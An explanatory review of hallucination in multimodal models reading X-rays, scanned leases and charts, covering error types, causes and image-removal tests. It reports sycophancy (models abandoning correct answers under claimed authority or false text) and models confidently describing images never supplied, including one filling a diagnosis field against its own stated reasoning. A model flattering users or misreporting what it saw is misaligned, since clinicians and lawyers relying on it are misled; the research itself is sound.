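# Hallucination in models that read images and text in clinical, legal and financial work

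## What these models do and what counts as a hallucination

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input and answers in text. A radiologist can ask it questions in ordinary language about an X-ray, a lawyer about a scanned contract, and an analyst about a page of charts. Some of the answers contain hallucinations, which are statements presented as fact that the image, the accompanying text or established knowledge does not support. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), researchers first used the word for machine translations that had nothing to do with the source text. They then applied it to summaries that added claims not in the document, and later to almost any fluent false statement. Partly for that reason, two studies that report a "hallucination rate" may be counting different things.

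### From pixels to words

A language model works on a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word or piece of a word, called a token. An image must be converted to the same form before the model can use it. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) describes the template that most current models share: a vision encoder, a connecting layer usually called the projector, and a language model.

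The model first cuts the image into a grid of small squares, called patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, gives a grid of 16 by 16, or 256 patches. The vision encoder turns the patches into vectors that carry information about shapes, textures and surroundings. The projector converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. In Qwen 2.5 VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, the converted vectors then enter the language model's context like the vectors of any other token, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

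Models differ in how much of the page each vector represents. Google's Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages these down to 256 vectors before the projector, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each vector then covers a block of 56 by 56 pixels. If a whole A4 page goes in at once, that is about 19 millimetres of its height, or three to four lines of ordinary print. The averaging may, but need not, destroy a digit in the small print. Anthropic's Claude models use one visual token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels, according to the company's documentation, so a scan of 1,000 by 1,400 pixels takes 36 × 50 = 1,800 tokens.

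Developers disagree about whether the encoder needs to be a separate, pretrained part. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained comparable models from scratch and found that an encoder trained together with the language model does as well as a pretrained one. Models with no encoder, where the patches go almost directly into the language model, did worse on questions about images. Enlarging the language model to make up for the missing encoder's parameters did not close the gap, which was largest on charts and text inside images, both common in legal and financial work. The main comparisons used small language models, of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

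Once the image is in the sequence, the language model writes its answer one token at a time. *CWCD* (2026) describes this for chest X-ray reports: the image vectors usually come first, the user's text follows, and each new token depends on both and on everything the model has already written. With v for the image vectors, x for the user's text and y for the answer, the probability of a whole answer is

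$$p(y \mid v, x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

where y with the subscript *t* is the token at position *t* and y with the subscript *<t* is all the tokens before it. So the image is only one of the things that make a word likely. Suppose the answer so far runs "There is a small left pleural". The next word will almost certainly be "effusion" (fluid around the lung), and it would be with a blank image too, because that is how such sentences go on. The dependence of an answer on what the image shows is called its grounding. No step in the basic process compares the finished sentence with the image, unless a developer adds one.

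### What a false statement contradicts

Three made-up documents will serve as examples. A chest X-ray shows a small pleural effusion on the left and no other abnormality. A scanned lease sets a rent of £2,400 a month for five years and lets the tenant leave at the end of year three on six months' notice. A bar chart shows revenue of $40 million in 2023, $50 million in 2024 and $45 million in 2025.

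A model's answer can contradict the image by placing an effusion on the right when the image shows it on the left. It can contradict the accompanying text by advising a client as landlord when the lawyer has written that the client is the tenant. It can also contradict established knowledge by reading a revenue chart correctly but explaining it with an accounting rule that does not exist. *HalluScope* (2026) defines hallucination in multimodal models by comparison with the same three things: the image, the accompanying text and established knowledge. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) uses two headings, faithfulness for agreement with the image and factuality for agreement with world knowledge.

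Liu and colleagues make the test more exact by requiring the scorer to name the source of truth, state which part of it the model had available, and decide which source takes precedence when two conflict. The scorer then breaks the answer into single claims and marks each one true, false or unknown. An answer with any false claim counts as a hallucination. In their example, a news article reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion against expectations of $2.3 billion. A summary gives the correct revenue but falsely says the company exceeded expectations, so it is a hallucination.

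The rule about conflicts matters more in professional work than it may seem. Suppose an email attached to the lease gives the rent as £2,600. An answer of £2,600 agrees with the email but contradicts the scan, so nobody can mark it right or wrong without first deciding which one governs.

A model can also make a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she "completed the manuscript in 1797", a detail missing from the reference text. Surveys call this an extrinsic hallucination, as opposed to an intrinsic one, which contradicts the source. Liu and colleagues would mark such a claim unknown and would not count it as a hallucination. For a lawyer or a radiologist, the wider definition, which counts it, seems better. If a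 model says that the parties signed a lease in London, that may be true, but a lawyer cannot rely on it if the page does not show it.

### Invention, misreading, omission and wrong inference

What a statement contradicts is a separate question from what went wrong in producing it. The table shows how four kinds of error apply to the documents above.

| | Chest X-ray | Scanned lease | Revenue chart |
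|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Reports a collapsed lung that the image does not show | Adds an option to renew that appears nowhere in the lease | Quotes a 2026 forecast that the chart does not contain |
| Misreading | Puts the effusion on the right | Gives the rent as £2,900 | Gives 2024 revenue as $60 million |
| Omission | Describes heart and bones and never mentions the effusion | Lists the tenant's rights without the right to leave early | Reports growth from $40 million to $45 million and leaves out the fall in 2025 |
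| Wrong inference | Finds the effusion and states as fact that the patient has heart failure | Quotes the early-exit clause correctly and concludes that the tenant can leave in year two | Reads both bars correctly and reports a 5% fall from 2024 to 2025 (it is 10%) |

Nearly all definitions of hallucination include inventions and misreadings, but they disagree about omissions. Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025), in *DREAM*, a position paper on nuclear medicine, found no agreed definition in medical imaging and recommended limiting the term to realistic-looking abnormalities that are false. They class a missing lesion as a general error. This definition suits their subject, software that produces or cleans up scans, where the typical danger is a small false lesion. Reviews of models that write reports tend to count omissions as well. Alshahrani and Behzad (2026), in *Hallucination in Medical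 Imaging AI*, and Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology*, both include missed findings.

The argument for not counting omissions as hallucinations is that a report can leave something out without saying anything false. A radiology report that fails to mention an effusion visible in the image, for example, may contain no false claims. In practice, omissions can be hard to separate from false statements. If the same report concludes "no abnormality", that conclusion is false. A lease summary that omits an early break clause also makes a false statement if it tells the tenant there is no way to end the lease before year five.

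A hallucination count is hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes omissions, because including them can reverse a comparison between models. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models on 856 chest X-rays, with three kinds of question for each image, and sorted 44,888 errors into eight types. Fabricated findings made up 50.3% and omissions 30.2%. The paper reports counts for every type for four of the models that generate text. With omissions included, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the fewest errors of the four: 8,057, against 8,501 for Qwen2-VL, 8,542 for LLaVA-NeXT and 9,519 for InternVL2. Without omissions it had the most, 6,996, while the others had between 5,641 and 6,901. A Gemini model was also the main judge of these answers, and all four models are well behind the leading ones of December 2026, so the figures are little help in deciding which model to buy today.

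A combined score for omissions and fabrications could also hide a trade-off between them. *Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested a correction method on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an older and small open model, and found that it reduced omissions but increased fabrications. It is safer to count omissions every time and report them separately, whether or not one calls them hallucinations.

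The sources split differently on whether wrong inference counts as hallucination. *Med-StepBench* (2026), a test for medical models, has a category of "reasoning hallucination" for answers that get the key visual elements right but draw a conclusion the evidence does not support. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, also include faulty reasoning, and extend the term to unsuitable treatment plans. Liu and colleagues object to this kind of extension, arguing that a model that has the facts right but chooses a poor action has made a planning error.

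Much of this disagreement goes away if one checks whether the output is a claim or a recommendation. "Revenue fell by 5%" is a false claim about the world, so it counts as a hallucination even though the model read both bars correctly. Advice to stay in the lease when leaving would be cheaper is a poor recommendation, but it may not rest on a false claim. Some tests use a broader definition. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) also counts failures to refuse a question and sycophancy, which is accepting a claim in the prompt even when the image contradicts it.

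### What professionals ask for and what a false detail costs

Radiologists use language models to draft structured reports, extract measurements and list possible diagnoses, according to Salehi and colleagues. Alshahrani and Behzad point out that the output can feed directly into decisions about biopsy, cancer staging and treatment. Wang and Li write that an invented pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can collapse it) could lead to an unnecessary chest tube, and a missed effusion could delay drainage.

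In law and finance, people mostly use these models to extract facts from documents. A lawyer might want the rent, the parties and the notice dates from a lease that exists only as a scan. An analyst might want the numbers behind a chart in a company's annual report. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, says the uses of its image-reading models include analyzing charts, extracting tables from images, recognizing text in documents and answering questions about documents.

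Small errors here can have serious financial consequences. If the lease summary leaves out the tenant's right to leave after year three and the tenant misses the notice date, the tenant owes two more years of rent, or £57,600. Misreading the 2024 bar as $60 million raises apparent growth from 25% to 50%, and any valuation based on that rate will also be wrong.

Fluency makes such errors harder to notice, because the model states wrong figures as confidently as right ones. Kim and colleagues note that medical hallucinations use the proper clinical terms and appear logically coherent, so it can take an expert to recognise them. The expert then has to go back to the image, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

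In August 2025, Anthropic's documentation warned that Claude may hallucinate on low-quality, rotated or very small images. Old scanned contracts are often at least one of these. OpenAI's help page on image inputs for ChatGPT lists medical use first among its limitations.

### Fabrication that needs no image

Most lawyers who have heard of AI hallucination have heard of invented court decisions, where a chatbot asked for precedent gives a case name, court and citation for a case that does not exist. This error can occur without an image. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a similar example, in which DeepSeek-V3, an open model, was asked for a researcher's birthday three times and gave three different wrong dates, although it was told to answer only if it knew. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes a medical version called evidence fabrication, in which the model supports its answer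 with a fictional study, statistic or guideline.

Invented citations and misread images need different checks. An invented case can be caught by checking a legal database, and a model with access to one has less need to produce citations from memory. No database records what a particular X-ray shows or what rent is written on a particular page, so those answers have to be checked against the image. A model can look up case law perfectly and still get the rent wrong, or it may read every scan correctly and still invent precedents.

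A multimodal model can both misread its input and make something up in one answer, and the two errors can look alike. Suppose a scanned brief cites a real decision at page 541 of a law report and the model copies it as page 547. The model has misread a digit, which a better legal database would not have prevented. But a lawyer who looks up the citation will find no such case and may well conclude that the model made it up.

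## How false statements arise when image and text are combined

When a model copies the page number 541 as 547, the image encoder may have failed to capture the last digit clearly, or the language model may have received a clear digit and written a different one. The error looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A sharper crop of the page can restore a lost digit, but it does little if the language model already received the digit clearly. Researchers distinguish these cases by examining the model's internals or changing one input at a time.

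### Detail lost before the language model

The projector is an obvious suspect, because it rewrites every image vector and often reduces their number. In Idefics2, an open model from 2024, 576 vectors per image become 64. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, measured what this step does in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each image x they found its k nearest neighbours, meaning the k images with the most similar vectors, before and after the projector, and calculated the overlap:

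$$R(x,k) = \frac{|N_{\text{before}}(x,k) \cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k)|}{k}$$

An overlap of 1 means the projector left the neighbours unchanged. LLaVA and Idefics2 kept roughly half of them, and Qwen2.5-VL only about a tenth.

Neighbourhood overlap is a poor guide to how much visual detail a model retains, because the projector can reorder an image's neighbours without losing detail. In a search test on photographs of 200 bird species, recall within the first five results rose after the projector from 11.7% to 26.4% for Qwen2.5-VL, which had by far the most reordering. Recall fell from 21.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% for Idefics2.

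Li and colleagues obtained better evidence by testing individual patches of an image. They trained a separate network to rebuild the encoder's vectors from the projector's output, and treated the patches it rebuilt badly as the ones that had lost detail. When asked "What is the fifth number?" about one photograph, LLaVA wrongly answered 18, and several patches covering the right answer were among the worst rebuilt. More generally, wrong answers were more common about areas that were rebuilt badly. This evidence is still indirect, since a better network might have recovered what theirs could not.

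### Detail that arrives but never reaches the answer

Researchers often use a linear probe to test whether information survives inside a model. The probe is a very simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors to predict one fact about the image. If it succeeds, the vectors contain that fact in a form that is easy to read off. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains probes at every layer of the encoder and of the language model to predict where a chart's data points lie. When the model gives a wrong answer about a point, perception failed if the encoder's vectors do not contain the point's position, and the language model failed to extract the position if they do.

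Models that read chest X-rays show something like an extraction failure. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models that answer "no" when asked about a pneumothorax that is present. Probes on the last layer detected the pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.716 in a Qwen model and, in two medical models, 0.746 (HuatuoGPT) and 0.851 (Lingshu), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models that answered incorrectly still represented the pneumothorax well enough for probes to beat chance, though more weakly than the models that answered correctly.

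Probes can also mislead, because many patients with a pneumothorax already have a chest drain and a probe may learn to detect the drain instead of the pneumothorax. On an older dataset where this is common, Lingshu's AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.598 when the researchers excluded positive cases with a drain. The higher figures above come from a second dataset with cleaner labels.

A probe can also get many answers right from the wording of the question alone. *MedProb* (2026) reports that a probe on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, an open model from Meta, picked the right answer for 82.4% of questions in one medical dataset (SLAKE) and 76.0% in another (VQA-RAD). A probe trained without the images still reached 67.2% and 68.4%, so the images added only 15.2 and 7.6 percentage points.

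Some visual information may be lost in the language model's later layers. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that, on tasks that involve outlining objects, visual information builds up over the first two-thirds of the layers and then drops steeply.

### What the language model expects to read

When the visual signal is weak or the model does not use it, the model can answer from its language prior, which is what it would predict from text alone. Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *When Semantics Mislead Vision* by editing photographs of signs. They changed "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and "PULL" to "PULLa", and the models still answered "MOTEL" and "PULL".

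An extra M is a small thing, and the encoder could simply have missed it. Their analysis of the layers suggests that the language model was at least partly responsible. For each wrong answer they took the first wrong token and compared its probability with that of the correct token at every layer ℓ:

$$S_\ell = \frac{P_\ell(\text{wrong})}{P_\ell(\text{wrong}) + P_\ell(\text{correct})}$$

They also measured how much of each layer's attention fell on the part of the image that contained the text. (Attention is the weight a layer gives to each vector when it updates the others.) In two small open models, Mini-Monkey and Qwen2.5-VL, the layers that attended less to the text favoured the wrong token more strongly, with rank correlations between −0.68 and −0.80 on three datasets. These correlations alone don't show that low attention caused the errors, but mixing a little of the layer that attended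 most to the text into the final layer also raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on their own test from 48.3 to 53.8. Apparently, the model had represented some of the correct letters, but they were lost in later layers.

The TextHalu-Bench test has 1,730 samples, chosen to include isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. People scored 96.8 on F1, which penalises both wrong and missing words. Two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 45.3 and 43.2. Some of that gap comes from hidden or low-contrast text in many of the photographs rather than from the models' expectations, so the edited signs are clearer evidence for the language prior.

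If a smudge hides two letters of "termination", the model's language prior will restore them correctly. The prior helps much less with a surname, an account number or a rent. The model may read "Smyth" as "Smith" because Smith is more common. In the lease from the previous section, £2,900 would fit the sentence as well as £2,400 does, so the surrounding words will not correct a misread digit. A model's accuracy on running text will therefore tend to be higher than its accuracy on names, codes and amounts, which are usually what a lawyer or analyst needs. The scene-text study did not test contracts or accounts, but it did test isolated numbers and rare strings, which are similar to the names, codes and amounts in those documents.

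Another way to measure the image's influence is to blur it gradually. In *MedVIGIL*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with 300 medical questions that cannot be answered without the image. They defined the image's contribution as accuracy above the score with no image, and looked for the blur at which this contribution fell below a fifth of its original size. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.9% with clear images and 9.1% with none, so its threshold was an accuracy of about 20.5%. It fell below that at a blur of 32 pixels. Qwen3.5-397B fell below its own threshold at 16 pixels, and GPT-4o not until 64.

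The paper describes this as the point where language takes over, which may be wrong for some models. Each question had five options, including one for inadequate evidence or a false premise. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of 9.1% is well below chance and may mean that it often declined to answer, as it should. HuatuoGPT-Vision's score of 20.6% with no image seems more consistent with continuing to pick diagnoses.

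### Accompanying text that overrides the image

Professional prompts often include claims about the image. For example, a referral note may mention suspected pneumonia, or a covering email may restate the rent. If the claim is wrong, the model has to rely on the image rather than the text to answer correctly.

Sometimes the question itself contains a false claim, as when a doctor asks for the size of a pneumothorax that does not exist. Radiologists wrote such questions for the MedVIGIL test, with an option that rejects the premise. In May 2026, Jiang and colleagues reported how often 16 models failed to choose that option. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest failure rate, at 22.0%, and Qwen3.5-9B had the highest, at 62.8%. GPT-5.5 failed 36.8% of the time, and a radiologist who had not helped to build the test failed 5.8% of the time.

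In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (September 2026), Lai and Huang studied how text that accompanies a question affects a model's answer. They used 998 images, half of them strange computer-generated pictures and half ordinary photographs. For each image, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question, the correct answer and three sentences, one true, one false and one irrelevant. In one case, the picture shows salt going into coffee and the false sentence describes sugar. Since the image and the question stay fixed, any change in the answer must come from the sentence. Lai and Huang ran six models in April and May 2026.

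The table shows percentage accuracy on the strange pictures. The last column is for a two-step method in which the model first describes the image without seeing the text.

| Model | No text | True text | False text | False text, two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 17.8 | 7.9 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3 | 44.1 | 66.7 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 35.7 | 22.0 | 41.7 | 80.0 |
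| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 29.3 | 52.3 | 79.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1 | 38.3 | 49.3 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 56.2 | 60.1 | 77.8 | 68.0 |

When GPT-5.1 received a false sentence, it adopted the false claim in 92.0% of cases, although the prompt instructed it to prefer the image in any conflict. But the other five models did better with a false sentence than with a true one or none at all, which would be unexpected if text simply overrode the image.

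The wording of the questions probably explains much of this. Many ask what is usual, such as "What food is usually heated in a microwave?", but the answer scored as correct is what the picture shows, in this case ice cream. A model that says "leftovers" has arguably answered the question. When a false sentence contradicts the picture, the conflict triggers the instruction to prefer the image. A true sentence creates no such conflict, so the model may keep answering the question as worded. GPT-5.1's results on the ordinary photographs are easier to interpret because the usual answer matches what is visible. On those photographs, a false sentence cut its accuracy from 64.0% to 39.1%.

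GPT-5.1 was much more accurate when prompts separated visual evidence from textual claims. On the strange pictures with false text, it scored 73.5% when a single prompt required it to list what the image showed and what the text claimed before answering. A two-step method reached 84.2%. The first call described the image without seeing the text, and the second received the question, the text and that description, then decided between the text and the description. When the first call could also see the text, accuracy was only 63.7%. Telling the model to ignore conflicting text gave 57.3%, and asking it to describe the image first, with the text in view, gave 24.5%. Some of the improvement may have come from making clear that the question was about the particular picture shown.

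Hiding the text from every model would be a mistake, because Qwen3-VL Instruct did worse with the two-step method than without it. The source of the false text also matters. When GPT-4o rewrote the false sentences for 100 of the strange pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with the ordinary prompt. The 7.9% shows that text can override the image almost completely, but it does not measure how often this happens in practice.

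Pressure from a named authority can have the same effect in medical models. In *To Agree or To Be Right?* (March 2026), Aranya and Desai tested six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,151 medical cases. Whenever a model answered correctly, they challenged it with a false alternative in three separate conversations. Each conversation cited a different authority: a senior radiologist who disagreed, a unanimous panel of five radiologists, or the latest professional guidelines.

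Qwen3-VL-8B gave up its original answer every time, on all three datasets, although it had assigned those answers an average probability of 0.88 to 0.91. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, kept its answer against the senior radiologist in 22.4% to 37.0% of cases but against the panel in only 3.0% to 5.4%. IDEFICS2 was the most resistant on one dataset, VQA-RAD, but even there it kept its answer against the guidelines only 36.8% of the time. A doctor who used one of these models for a second opinion would mostly get an answer that repeated their own.

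Aranya and Desai also report a trade-off in which models that hallucinate less are more sycophantic. This claim is weaker than it looks. Their hallucination score does not count false statements. It measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, after a calculation that gives more weight to what the image contributes:

$$\text{L-VASE} = H\big(\text{softmax}(1.5\,\ell_{\text{light}} - 0.5\,\ell_{\text{heavy}})\big)$$

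Here the two ℓ terms are the model's raw scores for each possible token when the image is lightly and heavily blurred, and H is entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. Their sycophancy score weights each surrender by the model's confidence in its original answer, so confidence alone will tend to give a model a low score on the first measure and a high one on the second. The correlation between the two measures was −0.53 across 18 model-dataset pairs, and it was not statistically significant when they averaged the results for each of the six models. The surrender rates are more useful than this correlation. LLaVA-1.5 did badly on both measures, with high uncertainty and almost no resistance.

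### Knowledge the model lacks

A model can identify a feature correctly, with no misleading text present, and still misinterpret it. On a brain MRI, for example, fluid usually appears bright in T2-weighted images and dark in T1-weighted ones. A model that reverses this rule will describe the fluid correctly but name the wrong type of image. The same kind of error can occur with company accounts, where brackets around a figure usually mean that it is negative. A model that has not learned this convention could copy the figure exactly but report a loss as a profit.

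In *ClinHallu*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often each kind of failure occurs. They took 7,031 questions from four medical datasets and gave each a reference answer in three stages: what the image shows, what medical knowledge applies, and how the two lead to the answer. Eleven models then answered in the same three stages. The researchers scored each model's knowledge after giving it the correct visual description, and its reasoning after giving it both the correct description and knowledge, so that earlier mistakes would not affect the scores for later stages. They also replaced stages one at a time to see how much the final answer improved.

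The type of failure that matters most depends on the dataset. On VQA-RAD, a set of fairly direct questions about radiology images, the models made visual errors in 42.9% of cases on average and knowledge errors in 13.7%. Giving them the correct visual description raised accuracy by 15.5 points, while giving them the correct knowledge raised it by 4.6. On MedXpertQA, which was much harder for most of the models, knowledge errors rose to 43.1%. Giving the models the correct knowledge raised accuracy on this set by 33.4 points, while giving them the correct description raised it by 13.8.

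Reasoning errors were rarer. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rates of the eleven models, averaging 25.8% for visual errors, 4.0% for knowledge errors and 2.3% for reasoning errors. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, had a reasoning error rate of 30.5%, partly because it often failed to complete its answer after the researchers replaced a stage.

A model can also answer correctly while misdescribing the image. On VQA-RAD, Qwen3-VL-32B answered 78.6% of questions correctly but made a visual error on 47.8%, so at least 26.4% of questions must have had both a correct answer and a faulty description of the image. Someone who checks only the final answer would miss the errors in these cases.

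The visual and knowledge rates warrant some caution because another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, wrote the reference stages. An automatic judge checked that these stages supported the known answer. Two evaluators with medical backgrounds checked the judge's scoring on a tenth of the cases and mostly agreed with it, but their agreement does not show that the references were right. A reference statement of the relevant knowledge may also reveal the answer, which would inflate the measured gain from supplying that statement.

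Medical training reduces errors caused by missing knowledge, but so does a better general model. The medically trained Lingshu-7B made knowledge errors in 27.3% of cases, compared with 45.5% for the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer and slightly larger general model, made them in 18.7%.

### Reasoning that drifts away from the image

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which should help them examine the image and check their conclusions. But as the reasoning gets longer, the model has more of its own text to draw on, and a mistake in an early description of the image can become a premise for the reasoning that follows.

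*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models hallucinated more on five tests that depend mainly on perception, at both 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The additional training for reasoning is the likely cause, because each reasoning model started from the model it was compared with.

Fang, Li and colleagues looked for the mechanism in models of 7 billion parameters in *Seeing Through the Chain* (February 2026). On 300 everyday photographs, the reasoning models gave a smaller share of their attention to the image than Qwen2.5-VL-7B did. This result is suggestive, but a longer text will take a larger share of attention even if the model makes equally good use of the image.

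Fang and colleagues then compared the reasoning chains with the final answers. When a chain mentioned something that was not in the picture, most of the answers did too, at a higher rate than for the model without reasoning. Chains without such errors almost always led to answers without them. Fang and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that errors in the chain cause errors in the answer, though easy photographs would produce accurate chains and accurate answers anyway. Their training experiment is more persuasive. They removed the least informative 10% of tokens from the models' own chains, retrained the models on the shortened versions without adding new information, and found fewer hallucinations.

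Length may not fully explain hallucinations. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) notes earlier work that attributes them to fading attention to the image, but identifies "divergent thinking" as a key cause.

Asking larger models to reason more sometimes raises their accuracy and sometimes lowers it. Lai and Huang asked their six models to compare the image and the false text step by step. This raised GPT-5.1's accuracy on the strange pictures from 7.9% to 48.1%, and also helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL Thinking. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 66.7% to 46.2% and Qwen3-VL Instruct's from 77.8% to 55.5%, and Kimi-K2.5 also did worse. Extra reasoning made almost no difference to reading odd strings. When Liu, Shu and colleagues told two small models to re-examine the text in the image and verify their answers, the models'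 scores on TextHalu-Bench rose by 0.3 and 0.2 points.

In ClinHallu, models made the fewest errors at the reasoning stage, but Yang and colleagues scored that stage only after supplying a correct description and the correct knowledge. The result shows that most of these models can draw the right conclusion from true premises. It doesn't rule out that long reasoning causes hallucinations by making the premises worse, as studies of reasoning models suggest. More reasoning is therefore most likely to help when the model has read the image correctly and the difficulty lies in comparing or calculating, as with growth rates from a chart. It is less likely to help when the model has misread a bar, because the calculation will start from the wrong number.

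## Checking whether an answer depends on the image

A model may misread part of an image, such as a bar in a chart, or it may ignore the image and answer from its language prior alone. An answer given without using the image can still be right. For example, "yes" is a fair guess if someone asks whether a heavy smoker's X-ray shows lung disease. High accuracy therefore does not prove that a model uses the image. The usual check is the image-removal test, in which evaluators ask the same question with and without the image and compare the answers.

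### How to run the test

The tester keeps the question fixed and changes the image. The table shows the main versions of this test, using the scanned lease from the first section, which gives the rent as £2,400 a month.

| Version | What the model receives | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The question and the scan | Normal accuracy |
| No image | The question alone | How often the text is enough, and whether the model notices that the scan is missing |
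| Blank image | The question and an empty page | Whether the model notices that the file contains nothing |
| Wrong image | The question and another lease, with a rent of £1,850 | Whether the answer follows the page |
| Told to guess | The question, a statement that the scan is missing and a request for a best guess | How much the model can work out from the text when it knows it is guessing |

*Mirage Probes* (2026) writes the basic comparison as

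$$r^{\text{img}} = M(x, q), \qquad r^{\emptyset} = M(\emptyset, q)$$

where M is the model, x the image, q the question and r the response. One matching pair of responses proves little. A model may report an effusion with the X-ray because it is visible, and without the X-ray because effusions are common. *Mirage Probes* notes that nobody can tell from a single answer, given with the image, whether the model relied on the image. One differing pair also proves little, because many models give different answers when asked the same thing twice. The test needs many questions, and preferably several runs of each.

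The prompt should also allow the model to decline. If it requires an answer, a model that would otherwise decline has to guess, and the tester can't distinguish it from one that failed to detect that the image was missing. Testers should count refusals and empty responses separately, because scoring them as wrong makes a cautious model look as if it depends heavily on the image.

### Describing images that nobody supplied

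The best-known study of this kind is *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), which came from Stanford University in March 2026. The researchers wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, handwriting and circuit diagrams. They sent these questions, which they call Phantom-0, to the models with no image and no further instructions. GPT-5 classed each response as a mirage, meaning a confident description of an image that was never supplied, unless the response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

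The leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. With no image to look at, Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations because a mirage invents the whole input rather than a detail. A mirage still fits the broad definition of hallucination, since no image supports the statement.

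The wording of the prompt made a large difference. A common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. Models detected missing images more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the programming interface, but that advantage disappeared when the prompt included "Number of attachments: 1". Hospital or office software could easily add such a line automatically, and then a failed upload might go unnoticed.

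An automatic judge that reads only the response might count too many mirages. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, tested a judge with the same instructions against human labels on 420 responses. The judge agreed well with people when the image was blank. When the image was real but wrong, the judge often labelled a response as a mirage when people considered it an accurate description of that image. Phantom-0 supplies no image, so its rates are probably more reliable than rates measured with wrong images.

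In medical questions, the invented findings tended towards disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a missing image and give a final diagnosis, 200 times for each of five types of medical image. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but diseases together outnumbered it, and they included heart attacks and melanoma. The test covered only one model, and asking for a diagnosis encourages a model to name a disease. An invented normal result can do as much harm. On Phantom-0, GPT-5 reported no acute abnormality on a chest X-ray that did not exist.

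Newer models still do this, though some do it rarely. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University sent 11,700 requests to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each request asked for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a picture of a skin mole that was described as attached but was missing. It also included a form whose diagnosis field the model could leave empty. Most requests gave the patient's age, sex and race. The university's account of the study, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), puts the share of invented diagnoses at 18%.

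The models varied widely around that average. GPT-5.4 named a disease in about half of the requests that described a patient, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never did. Claude Opus 4.7 invented diagnoses for only 6 of the 36 combinations of patient and image type. The prompts differed from those in Phantom-0 and the form made it easy to decline, so the gap between 18% and the 60% on Phantom-0 does not measure progress.

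In Claude's worst case, the patient was a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole", and Claude answered melanoma 94 times out of 100. When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", Claude declined all 100 times. The same substitution hardly changed GPT-5.4's answers in its own worst skin case. A tester who tries only one wording could easily miss a failure like Claude's.

In 62 of the 94 melanoma responses, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that the image was missing but still named a disease in the diagnosis field. A person reading the reasoning would probably count these as refusals. Software that reads only the diagnosis field would relay a melanoma diagnosis, so a tester should score whichever field the software uses.

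### Exam scores without the images

A missing image is fairly rare in practice. The larger worry is that models ignore images they do receive, and that published test scores hide this. Asadi and colleagues gave four models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, six standard tests with and without images. They define a mirage score as

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

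On average the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The average for a single test ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical tests were near the top of that range.

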